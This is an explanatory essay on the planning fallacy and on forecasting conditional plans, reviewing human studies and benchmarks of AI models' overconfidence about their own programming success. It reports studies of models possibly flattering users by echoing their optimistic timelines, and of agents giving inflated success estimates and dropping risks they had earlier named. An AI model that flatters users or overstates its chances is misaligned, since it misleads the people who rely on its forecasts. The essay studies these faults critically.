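Raymond Arnold, who designs exercises to improve planning, watched people turn a convenient assumption into a confident forecast in an exercise using the puzzle game *Baba Is You*. Players normally solve its puzzles by moving things around to see what happens, but Arnold asked them to write a complete plan before making a move, give each step a probability, and try to solve the puzzle on their first attempt.

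He tested the exercise separately on three junior researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Two were new to the game and solved the first few levels without much trouble before reaching a harder one. All three eventually decided that their level looked impossible unless some doubtful assumption was true. They said they wouldn't normally have thought the assumption likely, but they gave it a probability of about 70%. When the plan failed, they found another doubtful assumption and gave that about 70% too. Together they made nine predictions, one lowered to 60% after an earlier failure, and all nine were wrong.

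If those probabilities had been accurate and the attempts independent, the chance of nine straight failures would have been about one in 40,000. But the attempts weren't independent, since each researcher made three, probably with the same misunderstandings. This was also an informal trial of a workshop, with no comparison group, so it can't show how common the mistake is. Arnold's girlfriend saw similar results with another small group. A later group, which included more experienced people, did better. One member solved the level on the first attempt, and another failed but had given a suitably low estimate. A third estimated a chance of about 50% before each of three attempts and failed every time.

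Readers of Arnold's account objected that the researchers' reasoning was more sensible than it looked. Puzzle game designers make sure that each level has a solution, so if a level can be solved only when some assumption is true, the assumption must be true. A player who has honestly ruled out everything else should think the remaining assumption is much more likely than she did at first.

The researchers mistakenly thought they had ruled out everything else. Suppose a player would normally give her assumption a 0.1 chance of being true. To raise that to 0.7 by ruling out alternatives, she has to be about two-thirds sure that she hasn't overlooked another solution. (If q is the probability that she has ruled out the alternatives, then q + (1 − q) × 0.1 = 0.7, so q is about 0.67.) One experienced player said that when he had "proved" a level impossible and started trying unlikely ideas, fewer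 than one in ten of them worked. He once spent hours trying to get past an obstacle in the final level, and eventually won with a different approach that avoided it.

Outside a game, the argument's other premise is also doubtful, because nobody has guaranteed that the firm can enter its new market profitably or that parliament will pass the campaign group's law. "The regulator has to say yes, or we have no business" is a good reason to work hard on the application, but it isn't evidence of what the regulator will decide.

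### Does an optimistic forecast help people succeed?

Some people accept that an optimistic forecast is too high but still defend it, because they think believing it makes people work harder and so makes success more likely. William James wrote in 1882 that belief is "one of the indispensable preliminary conditions" of achieving what one wants. Researchers have tested this idea by changing people's forecasts and observing how those people then behave.

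Buehler, Peetz and Griffin (2010), in *Finishing on time*, ran four experiments that used anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to stay close to a value the person has just considered, to nudge people towards earlier or later predictions. They recorded when people started or finished the task. The nudged predictions changed when people finished tasks done in one continuous session, but not tasks that took several sessions. The researchers concluded that a prediction helps people get started but that its influence fades over a long project with many stages. Most business and policy plans describe projects of that kind, so the experiments give little reason to make their forecasts more optimistic.

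Two other results fit this pattern, though neither is as strong. In *The Effect of Accuracy Motivation and Directional Motivation on the Optimistic Bias* (1995), MacDonald had people solve anagrams and predict how long the next round would take. In her second study, people who could win a prize for speed predicted shorter times and finished faster. But the prize could have caused both changes, so the study doesn't show that the optimistic predictions made anyone quicker. In 1997, Buehler, Griffin and MacDonald found that people expecting a tax refund predicted earlier finish dates for their tax returns than other people predicted for theirs, but sent them in no earlier.

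People also expect too much of optimism. Tenney, Logg and Moore (2015), in *(Too) Optimistic About Optimism*, gave people a practice test and then feedback designed to make them more or less optimistic about the real one. On tests of mathematics and of guessing ages, optimism improved performance less than other participants had predicted. In a separate experiment that also measured persistence, optimism made people keep going longer. Tenney and colleagues also describe an earlier study of 64 undergraduates, in which students led to believe that they were good at a verbal task attempted more problems but didn't get more of them right.

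Persistence still has some value, especially when a project would fail mainly because people gave up. But the optimism behind it may also keep someone working on a plan that she should have dropped.

Most people seem to understand that optimism suits some moments better than others. In another experiment, Tenney and colleagues described Jane, who has invested in a new business with a 65% chance of success, and asked 80 people how likely she should believe success to be. The participants recommended more optimism when Jane needed motivation to work hard than when she had important decisions to make, such as how to plan her other finances.

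This advice is hard to follow when the same document has to serve both purposes. Tenney told the David Eccles School of Business that entrepreneurs pitching to investors are among the people most expected to be optimistic. But the investors are still deciding whether to invest, so they need an accurate forecast even if the founder would work better with an overoptimistic one. The founder can encourage her staff without misleading anyone by telling them that they have a 75% chance of meeting the target once the licence, the distributor and the hire are in place. She should give the investors both that figure and the unconditional 32%.

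## Do AI systems overstate the chances of the plans they write?

A founder who should give her investors both figures, the 75% and the 32%, may well ask an AI model to write the plan and work out the odds. In a related area, most models that researchers have tested overestimate their own chances of completing programming tasks. There is less evidence about business plans and policy proposals, and a benchmark designed to measure optimism in models mostly measures something else.

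### Forecasts of their own success

Programming suits this kind of research because tests quickly show whether a program works. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 tasks that required substantial changes to real software. The models worked as agents, able to read files, run commands and revise their work without a person directing each step. A second agent, built on the same model, estimated the chance of success at several points. Before the work began, it could read the task and the existing code but couldn't run anything. During the work it saw the steps taken so far, and afterwards it saw the finished patch (the proposed change to the code).

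| Average estimate of success | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Halfway | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| Three quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| After the work, when told to look for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| **True success rate** | **35%** | **22%** | **27%** |

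Before starting, Gemini 3 Pro rated its success as almost certain, but it failed nearly four in five tasks. The only estimate below the true success rate came from Claude Opus 4.5 three quarters of the way through. That estimate doesn't seem to reflect insight into which tasks were going badly, because Opus's estimates fell more on the tasks it went on to complete (46 points) than on those it failed (38 points).

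The estimates distinguished poorly between successes and failures at every stage. In a randomly chosen pair of one success and one failure, the estimate made after the work was higher for the success only 51% to 58% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. Estimates made before the work did slightly better, at 53% to 64%, though with so few tasks the difference could be chance. The thesis students in the planning fallacy experiments were also too optimistic, but those who predicted earlier finishes did tend to finish earlier.

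A task to add a dark-mode option to a web browser shows how a condition can drop out of a forecast. Before the work, the agent put the chance of success at 45% and said the biggest risk was that the programmer might not know the exact name of a setting. After seeing the patch, the reviewing agent raised the estimate to 82% because the logic seemed sound. The reasons Kaddour and colleagues quote no longer mention the setting's name, and the patch failed.

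Telling the reviewer to look for bugs lowered the estimates by 12 to 15 points. GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates equally for good and bad patches, so the instruction didn't help it tell them apart. The other two models lowered their estimates more for bad patches, though again the difference could be chance. Asking a different model for a second opinion would have helped little. In 87% of cases, all three models agreed before the work began on whether the task would succeed, and only 13% of those shared forecasts were right.

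Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found overconfidence on easier tasks too. They tested successive models from three families (Meta's Llama, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude) on 1,140 short Python programming tasks. Every model predicted a higher success rate than it achieved. Overconfidence fell steadily as Claude models became more capable, but showed no trend in the other two families. Most of the models were better than chance, though far from perfect, at predicting which tasks they would complete.

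In a second experiment, the researchers offered each model nine programming contracts in a row, chosen so that it could complete half of them. The model earned a dollar for each contract it completed and lost a dollar for each one it accepted but failed. After some failures, Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half of the contracts, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and roughly broke even. All the models chose sensibly given their own estimates of success, so the losses came from errors in those estimates.

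When Barkan and colleagues asked for a new estimate after every step of longer tasks, Claude's Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked, but the agents in the 2026 study lost confidence. The two studies used different models and tasks. In the 2026 study, a separate agent also watched the work with instructions to look for signs of confusion, which may have encouraged doubt.

Newer versions have replaced all of these GPT, Gemini and Claude models, but some of their successors have the same problem. *Blind Spots* (2026) tested models on tasks they do by typing commands into a computer terminal. The large model GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 points on one set of tasks and 15 on a harder set. The much smaller Qwen3.5-9B overestimated its own by 38 and 41 points. The models lowered their forecasts on the harder set, but by less than their success rates fell.

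*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) reports preliminary experiments in which Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overestimated their own scores by about 20 points, while the newer Claude Opus 5 mostly underestimated its own. A user therefore can't assume that the latest model is overconfident because its predecessor was.

Models usually expect their own work to take longer than it does, which is the opposite of the planning fallacy in its original form, expecting to finish too soon. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, found that models overestimated how long their tasks would take by a factor of four to seven, often predicting minutes for work that took seconds. Models learn how long tasks take from text about people, who work more slowly. Most of the forecasts in *AgentTime*, whose main experiments used Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, were also too long.

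None of these studies shows why the models overrate their chances of success. A model might estimate its chance of success assuming it has understood the problem correctly, then report this as the overall chance. It might just as well tend to give high numbers in general. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need a second estimate from each model with the assumption stated, as Griffin, Dunning and Ross obtained from people.

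### What OptimismBench measures

The largest recent study of optimism in models outside programming is *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026). The researchers wrote 60 short scenarios about everyday life, study, work, business, public policy and health. In one, the owner of a clothing shop is thinking of selling online. The researchers asked 16 models for the probability that the venture would succeed and, separately, for the probability that it would not. They then calculated a score called Skew, treating positive values as optimism and negative values as pessimism. Fourteen models scored above zero, and the other two, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored below.

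If S is the model's percentage for success and F its percentage for failure, the definition is:

Skew = S − (100 − F)

Removing the brackets gives:

Skew = S + F − 100

Swapping S and F leaves the score unchanged, so Skew can't distinguish optimism from pessimism. It shows only whether the two answers add up to more or less than 100. They should add up to exactly 100, because each pair of outcomes covers every possibility. Skew is therefore a useful test of coherence, but coherent forecasts can still be far too optimistic.

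An advisor that gives every plan a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of failure has a Skew of zero, even if most of the plans fail. An advisor that gives a plan a 40% chance of success and a 75% chance of failure has a Skew of +15, which the benchmark counts as optimism. The paper's own examples have the same problem. The paper opens with a model that gives a start-up a 70% chance of success and a 15% chance of failure, which would make its Skew −15, or pessimistic. In an appendix, GPT-5.4 gives a student a 72% chance of passing an exam and a 20% chance of failing, which the paper calls pessimistic.

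Fortunately, Cho and Koshiyama also report the two answers separately for six of the models, from a smaller pilot:

| Model | Average chance of success | Average chance of failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3 | 55.8 | 113.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2 | 55.5 | 109.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8 | 56.4 | 106.2 |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8 | 51.2 | 105.0 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1 | 55.6 | 103.7 |
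| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4 | 48.9 | 92.3 |

The benchmark classes the first five models as optimistic, yet three of them thought failure more likely than success on average. GPT-5.4-mini, which has the highest Skew of the six, overstated both chances by similar amounts. The researchers recognise this and call it "joint inflation" instead of optimism, but their headline count of fourteen optimistic models doesn't reflect the distinction. (Their text also gives a second pair of figures for this model, 56.7 and 56.4, which are closer still.)

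The table also doesn't show that the models are pessimistic. The scenarios are invented, so nobody knows how often such ventures succeed. When asked about success, all six models would give estimates that were too high if the true rate were 40% and too low if it were 60%. For the same reason, the data don't support the paper's conclusion that Sonnet judges the risks about right and underestimates the opportunities. That conclusion would be true only if the correct average were close to 50%.

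Still, a high Skew affects the answers people get about their plans. When asked whether a venture will succeed, GPT-5.4-mini gives an average probability of 57%. When asked whether the venture will fail, it gives 56%, which implies a 44% chance of success. Skew is the gap between the two estimates of success, about 13 points. People tend to ask whether their plans will work, so they will usually get the higher estimate. The model may favour whichever outcome the question mentions, in which case someone who asks only about failure will get an answer that is too pessimistic.

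The same algebra changes how to interpret a smaller pilot, in which seven models rated how strongly they would recommend acting and not acting. Llama 3.3-70B had a Skew of about −70, which means its two ratings added up to only about 30 out of a possible 200. Zero on this scale means strongly advising against something, so the model was advising against both acting and not acting. The researchers read this as caution, but a cautious advisor would have recommended one of the two.

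### What moves a model's estimate

Other parts of the study don't depend on Skew and are more relevant to plans. Cho and Koshiyama added one sentence to a scenario, favourable in one version and unfavourable in the other. For a start-up, the favourable sentence was that it had kept several customers through repeated contracts, and the unfavourable one was that its costs were growing almost as fast as its revenue. The difference between the two versions averaged 20.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 25.8 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

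Some movement is reasonable, since loyal customers are evidence that a business will survive. Without known outcomes, the experiment can't show whether the forecasts moved too far. But the author of an ordinary business plan chooses what to include, so the plan contains dozens of favourable sentences and few unfavourable ones. A model forecasting from such a plan would have to allow for that selection, and these results suggest that even one selected fact can change a forecast substantially.

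The distortion disappeared when the scenario stated how often something succeeds. When told that a graduate programme accepts 25% of applicants, every model gave 25% as the chance of acceptance, and the average offset across such items was zero. This was an easy test, because the models only had to repeat the number or do simple arithmetic. Real plans rarely come with the success rate of similar plans, and someone has to decide which plans are similar. Still, the result suggests that models will use such a figure if they have one.

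A warning worked less well. When the researchers told GPT-5.4 that AI systems tend to be too optimistic and asked it to correct for this, its average estimate fell by 3.6 points. A uniform drop like that would make an overconfident model more accurate and an accurate one less so.

The models also answered questions about the rules of probability. Five of them committed the conjunction fallacy in at most 10% of cases. They did worse when evidence accumulated. The probability of success should rise with each favourable fact, as the firm's does with each condition it meets, but in English between 28% and 33% of the models' changes went in the wrong direction. An advisor with this fault could list sensible conditions and then fail to update its forecast properly as they were met.

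Post-training had a large effect on Skew, but the direction depended on the model family. The researchers compared eleven raw language models with the assistants built from them. Post-training lowered Skew by 6 to 16 points in all five Qwen pairs and raised it by 15 to 41 points in all four Llama pairs. It also raised Skew by 54 points in one small Gemma model. It lowered Skew slightly in a Mistral model, but the raw version of that model gave a usable answer only about a tenth of the time.

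The paper describes the Llama result as an increase in optimism, but Skew can't establish that. The smallest Llama model's answers added up to about 66 in its raw version and about 107 in its assistant version, which is closer to the coherent total of 100. Post-training brought the total closer to 100 in five of the eleven pairs and took it further away in six. The researchers suspect that the families differ because Qwen's developers put more weight on truthfulness in training and Llama's put more on helpfulness, but they haven't tested this.

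Most of the 16 models are no longer current. OpenAI has replaced GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic has replaced its three Claude models, and Google and Zhipu have newer models than Gemini 3.1 and GLM-4.7-flash. The others were GLM-4.5-Air, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Llama 3.3-70B, Qwen3-235B, Qwen3-Next-80B, Mistral Large and Mistral Small. Because post-training had such varied effects, these models' scores are weak evidence about their successors.

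### Flattery and the user's own optimism

When a model predicts that a founder's plan is likely to succeed, the prediction may reflect sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Post-training often rewards answers that people rate highly, and people may give higher ratings to answers that praise their plans. Sycophancy would be a different problem from faulty forecasting, since a sycophantic model might forecast a stranger's plan accurately but be too optimistic about the user's.

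To test whether sycophancy caused the bias they had found, Cho and Koshiyama changed whom the scenario was about. It was a stranger in one version, "you" in another, and a close friend asking for advice in a third. The results changed by less than 2 points, so they concluded that sycophancy wasn't the cause.

That test was too weak to settle the question. No user in it had written the plan, put money into it or said how much they hoped it would work, so there was little to prompt flattery. The researchers could also have missed any flattery if they compared Skew between the versions, because Skew doesn't change when a model raises the chance of success by 10 points to please a user and lowers the chance of failure by the same amount.

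Research on how a user's message affects a model's answer gives a stronger reason for concern. *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs, 2026) tested eight models with multiple-choice questions designed to reveal nine human biases, including the planning fallacy. Each question had a neutral version and a version worded to provoke the bias, and the score measured how far the answer shifted between them. The models answered some questions with no earlier conversation, others after a neutral message from a user, and others after a message in which the user displayed one of the nine biases.

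Even a neutral message raised the average bias score in seven of the eight models, and a biased message usually raised it less. The researchers suggest that an openly stated bias triggers a resistance that the models acquired in post-training. The planning fallacy was the exception, the only bias that rose above its starting level in every model, whichever bias the user displayed. A user who commits the planning fallacy typically mentions a short timetable and makes no extreme claim, so the model may have nothing obvious to resist.

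Averaged across all nine biases, a message that displayed a bias drew no more of that bias from the models than a message that displayed a different one. For the planning fallacy alone, however, a further analysis found that users who committed it drew more of it from the models than users with other biases did, in seven of the eight models (elsewhere the paper says eight). A founder who tells a model that she expects to open in spring may therefore get back a plan with a spring opening.

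Flattery is a plausible cause of overly optimistic plans, but the model might instead treat the founder's date as information, because she knows her business better than it does, or continue the conversation in the same vein. The effects were also small on average, the conversations were short, and the models were old: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, two sizes of Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5-72B, Phi-4, Gemma 2-9B and DeepSeek-V3. Neither study isolates flattery, which would require comparing forecasts for the same plan when the user presents it as her own and when she presents it as a rival's.

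### "If" statements and missing conditions

An advisor might confuse a plan with a prediction because it handles the word "if" badly. *If Probable, Then Acceptable?* (Orth, Mondorf and Plank, 2025) tested how four models judge statements such as "If Nicole sunbathes on the beach, then she will get sunburned." The models read a short description of Nicole, who has sensitive skin, and rated how likely she was to get sunburned, supposing that she sunbathed. In separate questions, they rated how probable and how acceptable the whole "if" statement was. The researchers used 144 such statements and compared the models' ratings with people's ratings from an earlier study.

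All four models rated an "if" statement more highly when its conditional probability was higher. Most of them, like people, also gave lower ratings when the two halves were unrelated, as in "If Nicole knows what a computer is, then she will get sunburned." People combined the two considerations more consistently than the models did, and the larger models weren't reliably closer to people than the smaller ones. The models were the smaller and larger versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, both of which have successors.

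So even these older models responded to conditional probability, which is necessary but not sufficient for keeping plans and predictions apart. Orth and colleagues didn't ask for the unconditional probability that Nicole would get sunburned, which should be much lower if she probably won't go to the beach. A model that gave the same answer whether or not it was told to suppose she goes would be reporting a conditional probability as a forecast.

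Models sometimes overlook conditions when they have to act on them. In formal planning problems, each action has preconditions, facts that must hold before the action is possible. For example, a door must be unlocked before a robot can carry a box through it. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) reports that four models often ignored preconditions and failed to reach the goal in most cases, even though the plans needed only 2 to 30 actions. The models tended not to check the current situation before acting when they had that option. They also rarely recognised that a problem was impossible, although the instructions warned that some were. These are failures to write workable plans rather than misjudged probabilities, but a model that hasn't noticed a condition can't include the chance of failing to meet it in an estimate.

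A model can also identify a condition and then leave it out of the calculation. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) asked 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write programs that predict risk. In one setting, a child-welfare agency wants to know how likely a child is to come to harm if the agency does not investigate a report. Its records include children whom it did investigate and often helped. A program that learns from all the records will estimate an average over investigated and uninvestigated children, weighted by the agency's past decisions. This is the reverse of the firm's mistake, because the agency needs a conditional probability and gets an average over both conditions.

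Without a hint, the six older models never wrote a suitable program for child welfare or for a similar problem in healthcare. Five newer models did so in 23% of cases for child welfare and 2% for healthcare, but in 78% for a problem about employment. With full instructions about what to estimate and how, nearly every program was suitable.

In 57% of their answers about child welfare, the newer models mentioned that past decisions had affected the records but then wrote a program that didn't correct for this. GPT-6 Astra, for example, explained correctly that its figures gave the risk under the agency's past practices, which wasn't what the agency needed. As with the American lawyers' lists of weaknesses, a careful sentence about assumptions is poor evidence that the accompanying number accounts for them.

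Even when the programs were suitable, the explanations usually left out the key assumption behind the method. The older models named it in only 2.4% of those cases, and the newer ones in 21.1%. Users can't be relied on to notice. Zhang and Coston cite an experiment in which expert analysts accepted their AI agent's preferred method in 86% of choices, although the researchers had assigned those preferences at random.

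### Long strategic plans

To test this directly, researchers would have models write long strategic plans with a probability of success for each, then compare those probabilities with what happened when people carried the plans out. Such a study is hard to find and may not exist yet. It would take years, and people never carry out most of the plans that models draft.

Research on AI-written strategy has mostly graded things other than whether models overstate their plans' chances. *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (2026) had five models move resources between the parts of a company in 13 scenarios. An automatic grader checked whether each plan obeyed the rules, such as limits on how much a unit could receive, and whether it suited the company's strategy. Gemma-4-27B and GPT-OSS-20B produced a valid plan every time, while Qwen-Plus, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Nemotron-9B each failed once or twice. These scores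 show whether a company could carry out a plan, but not whether the model would answer truthfully about the plan's chance of working.

The claim that AI advisors overstate the chances of long strategic plans therefore rests on indirect evidence, most of it from programming. The problem may be worse for strategic plans than for code, since a developer can train a model on millions of programming tasks whose results arrive within minutes, while a market entry takes years and happens once. On the other hand, to forecast its own work a model may need knowledge of its own abilities that it doesn't need to judge a firm's prospects. In the six-model table from *OptimismBench*, the average estimates of success for other people's ventures were all between 43% and 58%, far below the 99% that Gemini 3 Pro gave its own code.

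## How can a plan's hidden assumptions be drawn out and given probabilities?

AI models, like the American lawyers, can name a condition and then ignore it when they estimate the odds. Planners and intelligence analysts have several methods for finding a plan's conditions, and forecasters have others for estimating how likely those conditions are. A language model could combine these methods, though the evidence for most of them is thin and almost all of it concerns people rather than AI models.

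### Finding the assumptions

RAND, an American research institute, developed assumption-based planning for the US Army, which was trying to plan up to 30 years ahead. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, describe it as a way to strengthen an existing plan rather than write a new one. It has five steps:

1. List the important assumptions. An assumption is an assertion about the future that underlies the plan, and it is important if the organisation would have to change the plan significantly were it false.
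2. Pick out the vulnerable ones, which some plausible event could break within the period the plan covers.
3. Choose signposts, events that would clearly show an assumption becoming more or less safe.
4. Choose shaping actions, which help an assumption to hold (or to fail, if failure would be welcome).
5. Choose hedging actions, which prepare the organisation in case the assumption fails anyway.

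For the firm that wants to enter a new country, the assumption that it will get a licence is both important and vulnerable. The regulator's decision on a similar firm might serve as a signpost. The firm could shape the outcome by meeting the regulator early, and hedge by building a website that takes orders from abroad.

An assumption is "important" here only if the plan would change much if the assumption were false. The Army assumed that it would fight alongside allies, but that assumption didn't count because the Army would have kept much the same plans if it had to fight alone. Its plans did depend heavily on the assumption that its long-range weapons would work.

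The most useful assumptions to find are often unstated. Dewar and colleagues recommend looking at the choices in a plan and asking what the world must be like for each to be right. For example, an army that stresses attack over defence must believe something about its enemies. A reader learns much less from a promise to train excellent soldiers, since no army would choose to train bad ones. The researchers read an Army planning document this way, interviewed the people who wrote it, and found 23 assumptions, eight of them unstated. One was that no enemy would have better long-range weapons than the United States.

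The method produces a list of conditions but no forecast. Dewar says in a later book, also titled *Assumption-Based Planning*, that a plan's chance of success "does not drive" the method. A planner who uses it learns that the regulator might refuse the licence, but not whether the chance of refusal is 5% or 50%. There is also little evidence that the method improves plans. Dewar and colleagues thought that no short-term test could prove it does, and that following one plan for years would prove nothing without a rival plan to compare it with. They pointed instead to planners who had found the method useful, but planners can like a method that doesn't improve their plans.

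Intelligence analysts use a similar method called the key assumptions check. As IrregularChat Wiki's *Structured Analytic Techniques (SATs)* summarises it, a group that includes some outsiders lists the assumptions behind a judgement and criticises them. The group then sorts them into supported, uncertain and unsupported, and revises the list. Sorting the assumptions this way is a rough step towards giving them probabilities.

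American agencies used such techniques more after their mistaken reports about Iraqi weapons, but they rarely checked whether the techniques worked. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce, 2015) found little or no evidence that any particular technique corrects the errors it is meant to. In the study's small sample of intelligence publications, the minority that used the techniques considered a wider range of outcomes, but that could be because the analysts who chose to use them were more careful.

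*Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, a dissertation that reviewed research on 12 techniques, found moderate to strong evidence for only three: brainstorming, devil's advocacy (having someone argue against the group's view) and a method for comparing rival hypotheses. The key assumptions check was not one of the three. Even devil's advocacy is disputed, since Artner and colleagues cite studies in which it sometimes made people more confident in the view they already preferred.

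### Imagining that the plan has failed

In a premortem, which the psychologist Gary Klein described in 2007, a team imagines that its project has failed and explains why. The leader presents the plan and announces that it has failed spectacularly. Each person privately writes down every reason they can think of, including ones they would normally be too polite to mention. They then take turns reading out one reason at a time, starting with the project manager, who later uses the list to improve the plan. In one of Klein's examples, a team member who had been silent until then said that the military software they were designing would run too slowly on laptops in the field.

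Klein cited a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington in support of the method. People who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. Klein wrote that imagining the event as certain improved people's ability to identify reasons correctly, but *The premortem*, a review of the research, points out that the experiment measured only the number of reasons, not their quality.

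Later studies tested whether premortems reduce confidence. In 2010, Veinott and colleagues had 178 students assess a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak. A premortem lowered their confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons, or cons alone. When the students then suggested solutions, confidence recovered most in the premortem group. In *Premortem* (2020), Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott asked 53 students about a university's plan for handling a security breach. Students who imagined that the plan had failed lost more confidence than those who imagined success or did an unrelated task. In a second experiment, groups and individuals lost similar amounts of confidence, so one person (or one model) may be able to do the exercise alone.

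These experiments measured how confident people were in a plan, not whether it would have worked. If Koehler is right that supposing something makes it seem more likely, imagining failure should lower confidence in a good plan as well as a bad one. A premortem is therefore safer for finding conditions than for setting probabilities.

There is better evidence that a premortem finds risks. In 2016, Gallop and colleagues asked 101 experienced managers and engineers to examine a plan for adding a new kind of fuse to a torpedo, based on a real project. Judges who assessed the results independently found that teams using a premortem had identified more risks that were both creative and plausible than teams that brainstormed. The premortem teams were also better at finding the serious problems that the real project had missed. In a 2017 thesis, *Improving Planning*, Peabody compared the premortem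 with imagining the worst case. The premortem produced more reasons in one experiment, but there was no significant difference in another.

The reasons for failure that people find in a premortem may be one-sided. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) reports three studies and a pilot with 2,345 people, who predicted basketball results, played fantasy football, set health goals or solved anagrams. The premortem lowered their confidence, but they blamed their imagined failures more on things outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck. They were also no more likely to do anything to improve their results. The American lawyers similarly overlooked their own skill and preparation. A premortem on the market entry might list many things the regulator could do but omit the possibility of a badly prepared application.

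Simply asking for reasons why things might go badly is less reliable. Sanna and Schwarz (2004) reported that this eliminated students' overconfidence about an exam, but Munnich, Ortega and colleagues (2018), in *Reducing the Overconfidence Effect and Planning Fallacy*, could not reproduce the result.

Product on Purpose's *Premortem* (2026) turns the exercise into instructions for AI agents, and acknowledges that all the evidence it cites comes from people. In the nearest test on models, Kaddour and colleagues instructed them to look for bugs. This lowered every model's estimates, but one model's estimates fell as much for good code as for bad.

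### Starting from similar projects

In reference-class forecasting, the forecaster chooses a set of similar projects, finds out how they went, and places the new project within the range of their outcomes. The idea came from Kahneman and Tversky, and in 2004 Bent Flyvbjerg and the consulting firm COWI turned it into official guidance for British transport projects.

Consultants first used the guidance on a tram line in Edinburgh. Its planners expected it to cost £320 million, including £64 million for unforeseen problems. The consultants estimated from past projects that a budget of £357 million had an even chance of being enough, and £400 million an 80% chance. The line opened three years late and cost about £628 million in the same prices.

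One in five projects should exceed a budget that has an 80% chance of being enough, so a single overrun can't discredit the method. But the consultants had warned that their figures were probably too low. The guidance applied to projects whose builders had made the final decision to go ahead, and the tram line hadn't reached that stage. A reference class can therefore contain a hidden condition. The same problem would arise if the firm compared itself with companies that already had a licence, a distributor and a manager in a new country, because their record is evidence about the conditional 0.75, not the unconditional 0.32.

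People can also disagree about which projects are similar. Someone predicting how long it will take to write a psychology textbook could look at all books, all textbooks or only psychology textbooks. The projects in a narrower class are more like the new one, but there are fewer of them. An optimist can also keep narrowing the class until only successes are left. A forecaster can guard against this by choosing the class before looking at the results, or by reporting the figures for two or three reasonable classes.

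### Trees of conditional questions

A tree of conditional questions connects a distant outcome to earlier events that would change its probability. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) developed a way to build such trees by interviewing experts. They tested it on whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, with 21 AI experts and a group of highly skilled general forecasters. The forecasting site Metaculus later posted four of the most informative questions, each paired with the extinction question, so that users could estimate the probability of extinction both if the earlier event happens and if it doesn't.

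A question is informative if its answer is likely to change the forecast. The tree questions that would be answered by 2030 were, on average, nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two forecasting sites. That comparison relied on conditional forecasts from only eight people, and nobody can yet check those forecasts against events.

The firm can make a similar calculation. If it gets the licence, its chance of meeting the sales target rises from 0.32 to 0.41, and if it doesn't, the chance falls to 0.10. The average change, weighted by the chance of each outcome, is 13 percentage points. Learning whether the firm gets a distributor changes the forecast by 25 points on average, partly because it can't get one without the licence. So the distributor's decision is the better signpost, though the firm must wait longer for it.

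Trees also let people disagree precisely. *All forecasting is conditional forecasting* suggests borrowing another forecaster's tree and filling in one's own probabilities. If the firm's lawyer thinks the chance of a licence is 0.9 instead of 0.7, she can change that number and see the overall forecast rise from 0.32 to 0.38. Changing the numbers won't help if she thinks the tree has the wrong branches.

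Describing the future in more detail doesn't always make predictions more accurate. Artner and colleagues describe two experiments by the psychologist Philip Tetlock in which developing scenarios made people's predictions worse. Support theory suggests this may be partly because describing each extra branch can make it seem likelier. Defenders of scenarios reply that intelligence agencies use them to outline possible futures for policymakers, not to predict which will happen.

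### A procedure for a language model

Hillebrandt (2026), in *Paper-to-Forecast*, describes a system in which language models turn research papers into forecasting questions, break the questions into parts, estimate the parts and reconcile the results of several methods. A similar procedure could work for plans. Applied to the firm, it might go like this:

1. The model writes the plan. The firm will apply for a licence, sign a distributor, hire a local manager and meet its sales target.
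2. The model lists what must be true, by asking what each choice in the plan takes for granted. In a separate session, it does a premortem, with instructions to include the firm's own mistakes. Suppose the combined list contains the licence, the distributor, the manager, a steady exchange rate and a translated product label.
3. The model removes each condition in turn and asks whether the result survives. A late label would delay sales by a week, so the model drops it from the list. Without the licence, the chance of success falls from 0.75 to 0.10, so the licence stays, as do the distributor and the manager. The exchange rate matters too, but the model keeps it as a stated background assumption behind all the figures.
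4. The model estimates each remaining condition, given the earlier ones. Its answers of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.8 multiply to 0.336.
5. The model forecasts the outcome with the conditions (0.75) and without them (0.10). Weighting the two gives 0.32.
6. In another session, without seeing the plan, the model looks for a reference class. Suppose it finds that 25 of 100 similar firms that applied for a licence went on to meet their targets.

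A simple program should do the arithmetic in the fifth step, so that no condition drops out of it.

Testing a plan by removing one condition at a time can miss conditions that matter. If two distributors are interested and the plan needs only one, it survives the loss of either, so the model might drop both from the list. It should replace them with the single condition that at least one distributor signs.

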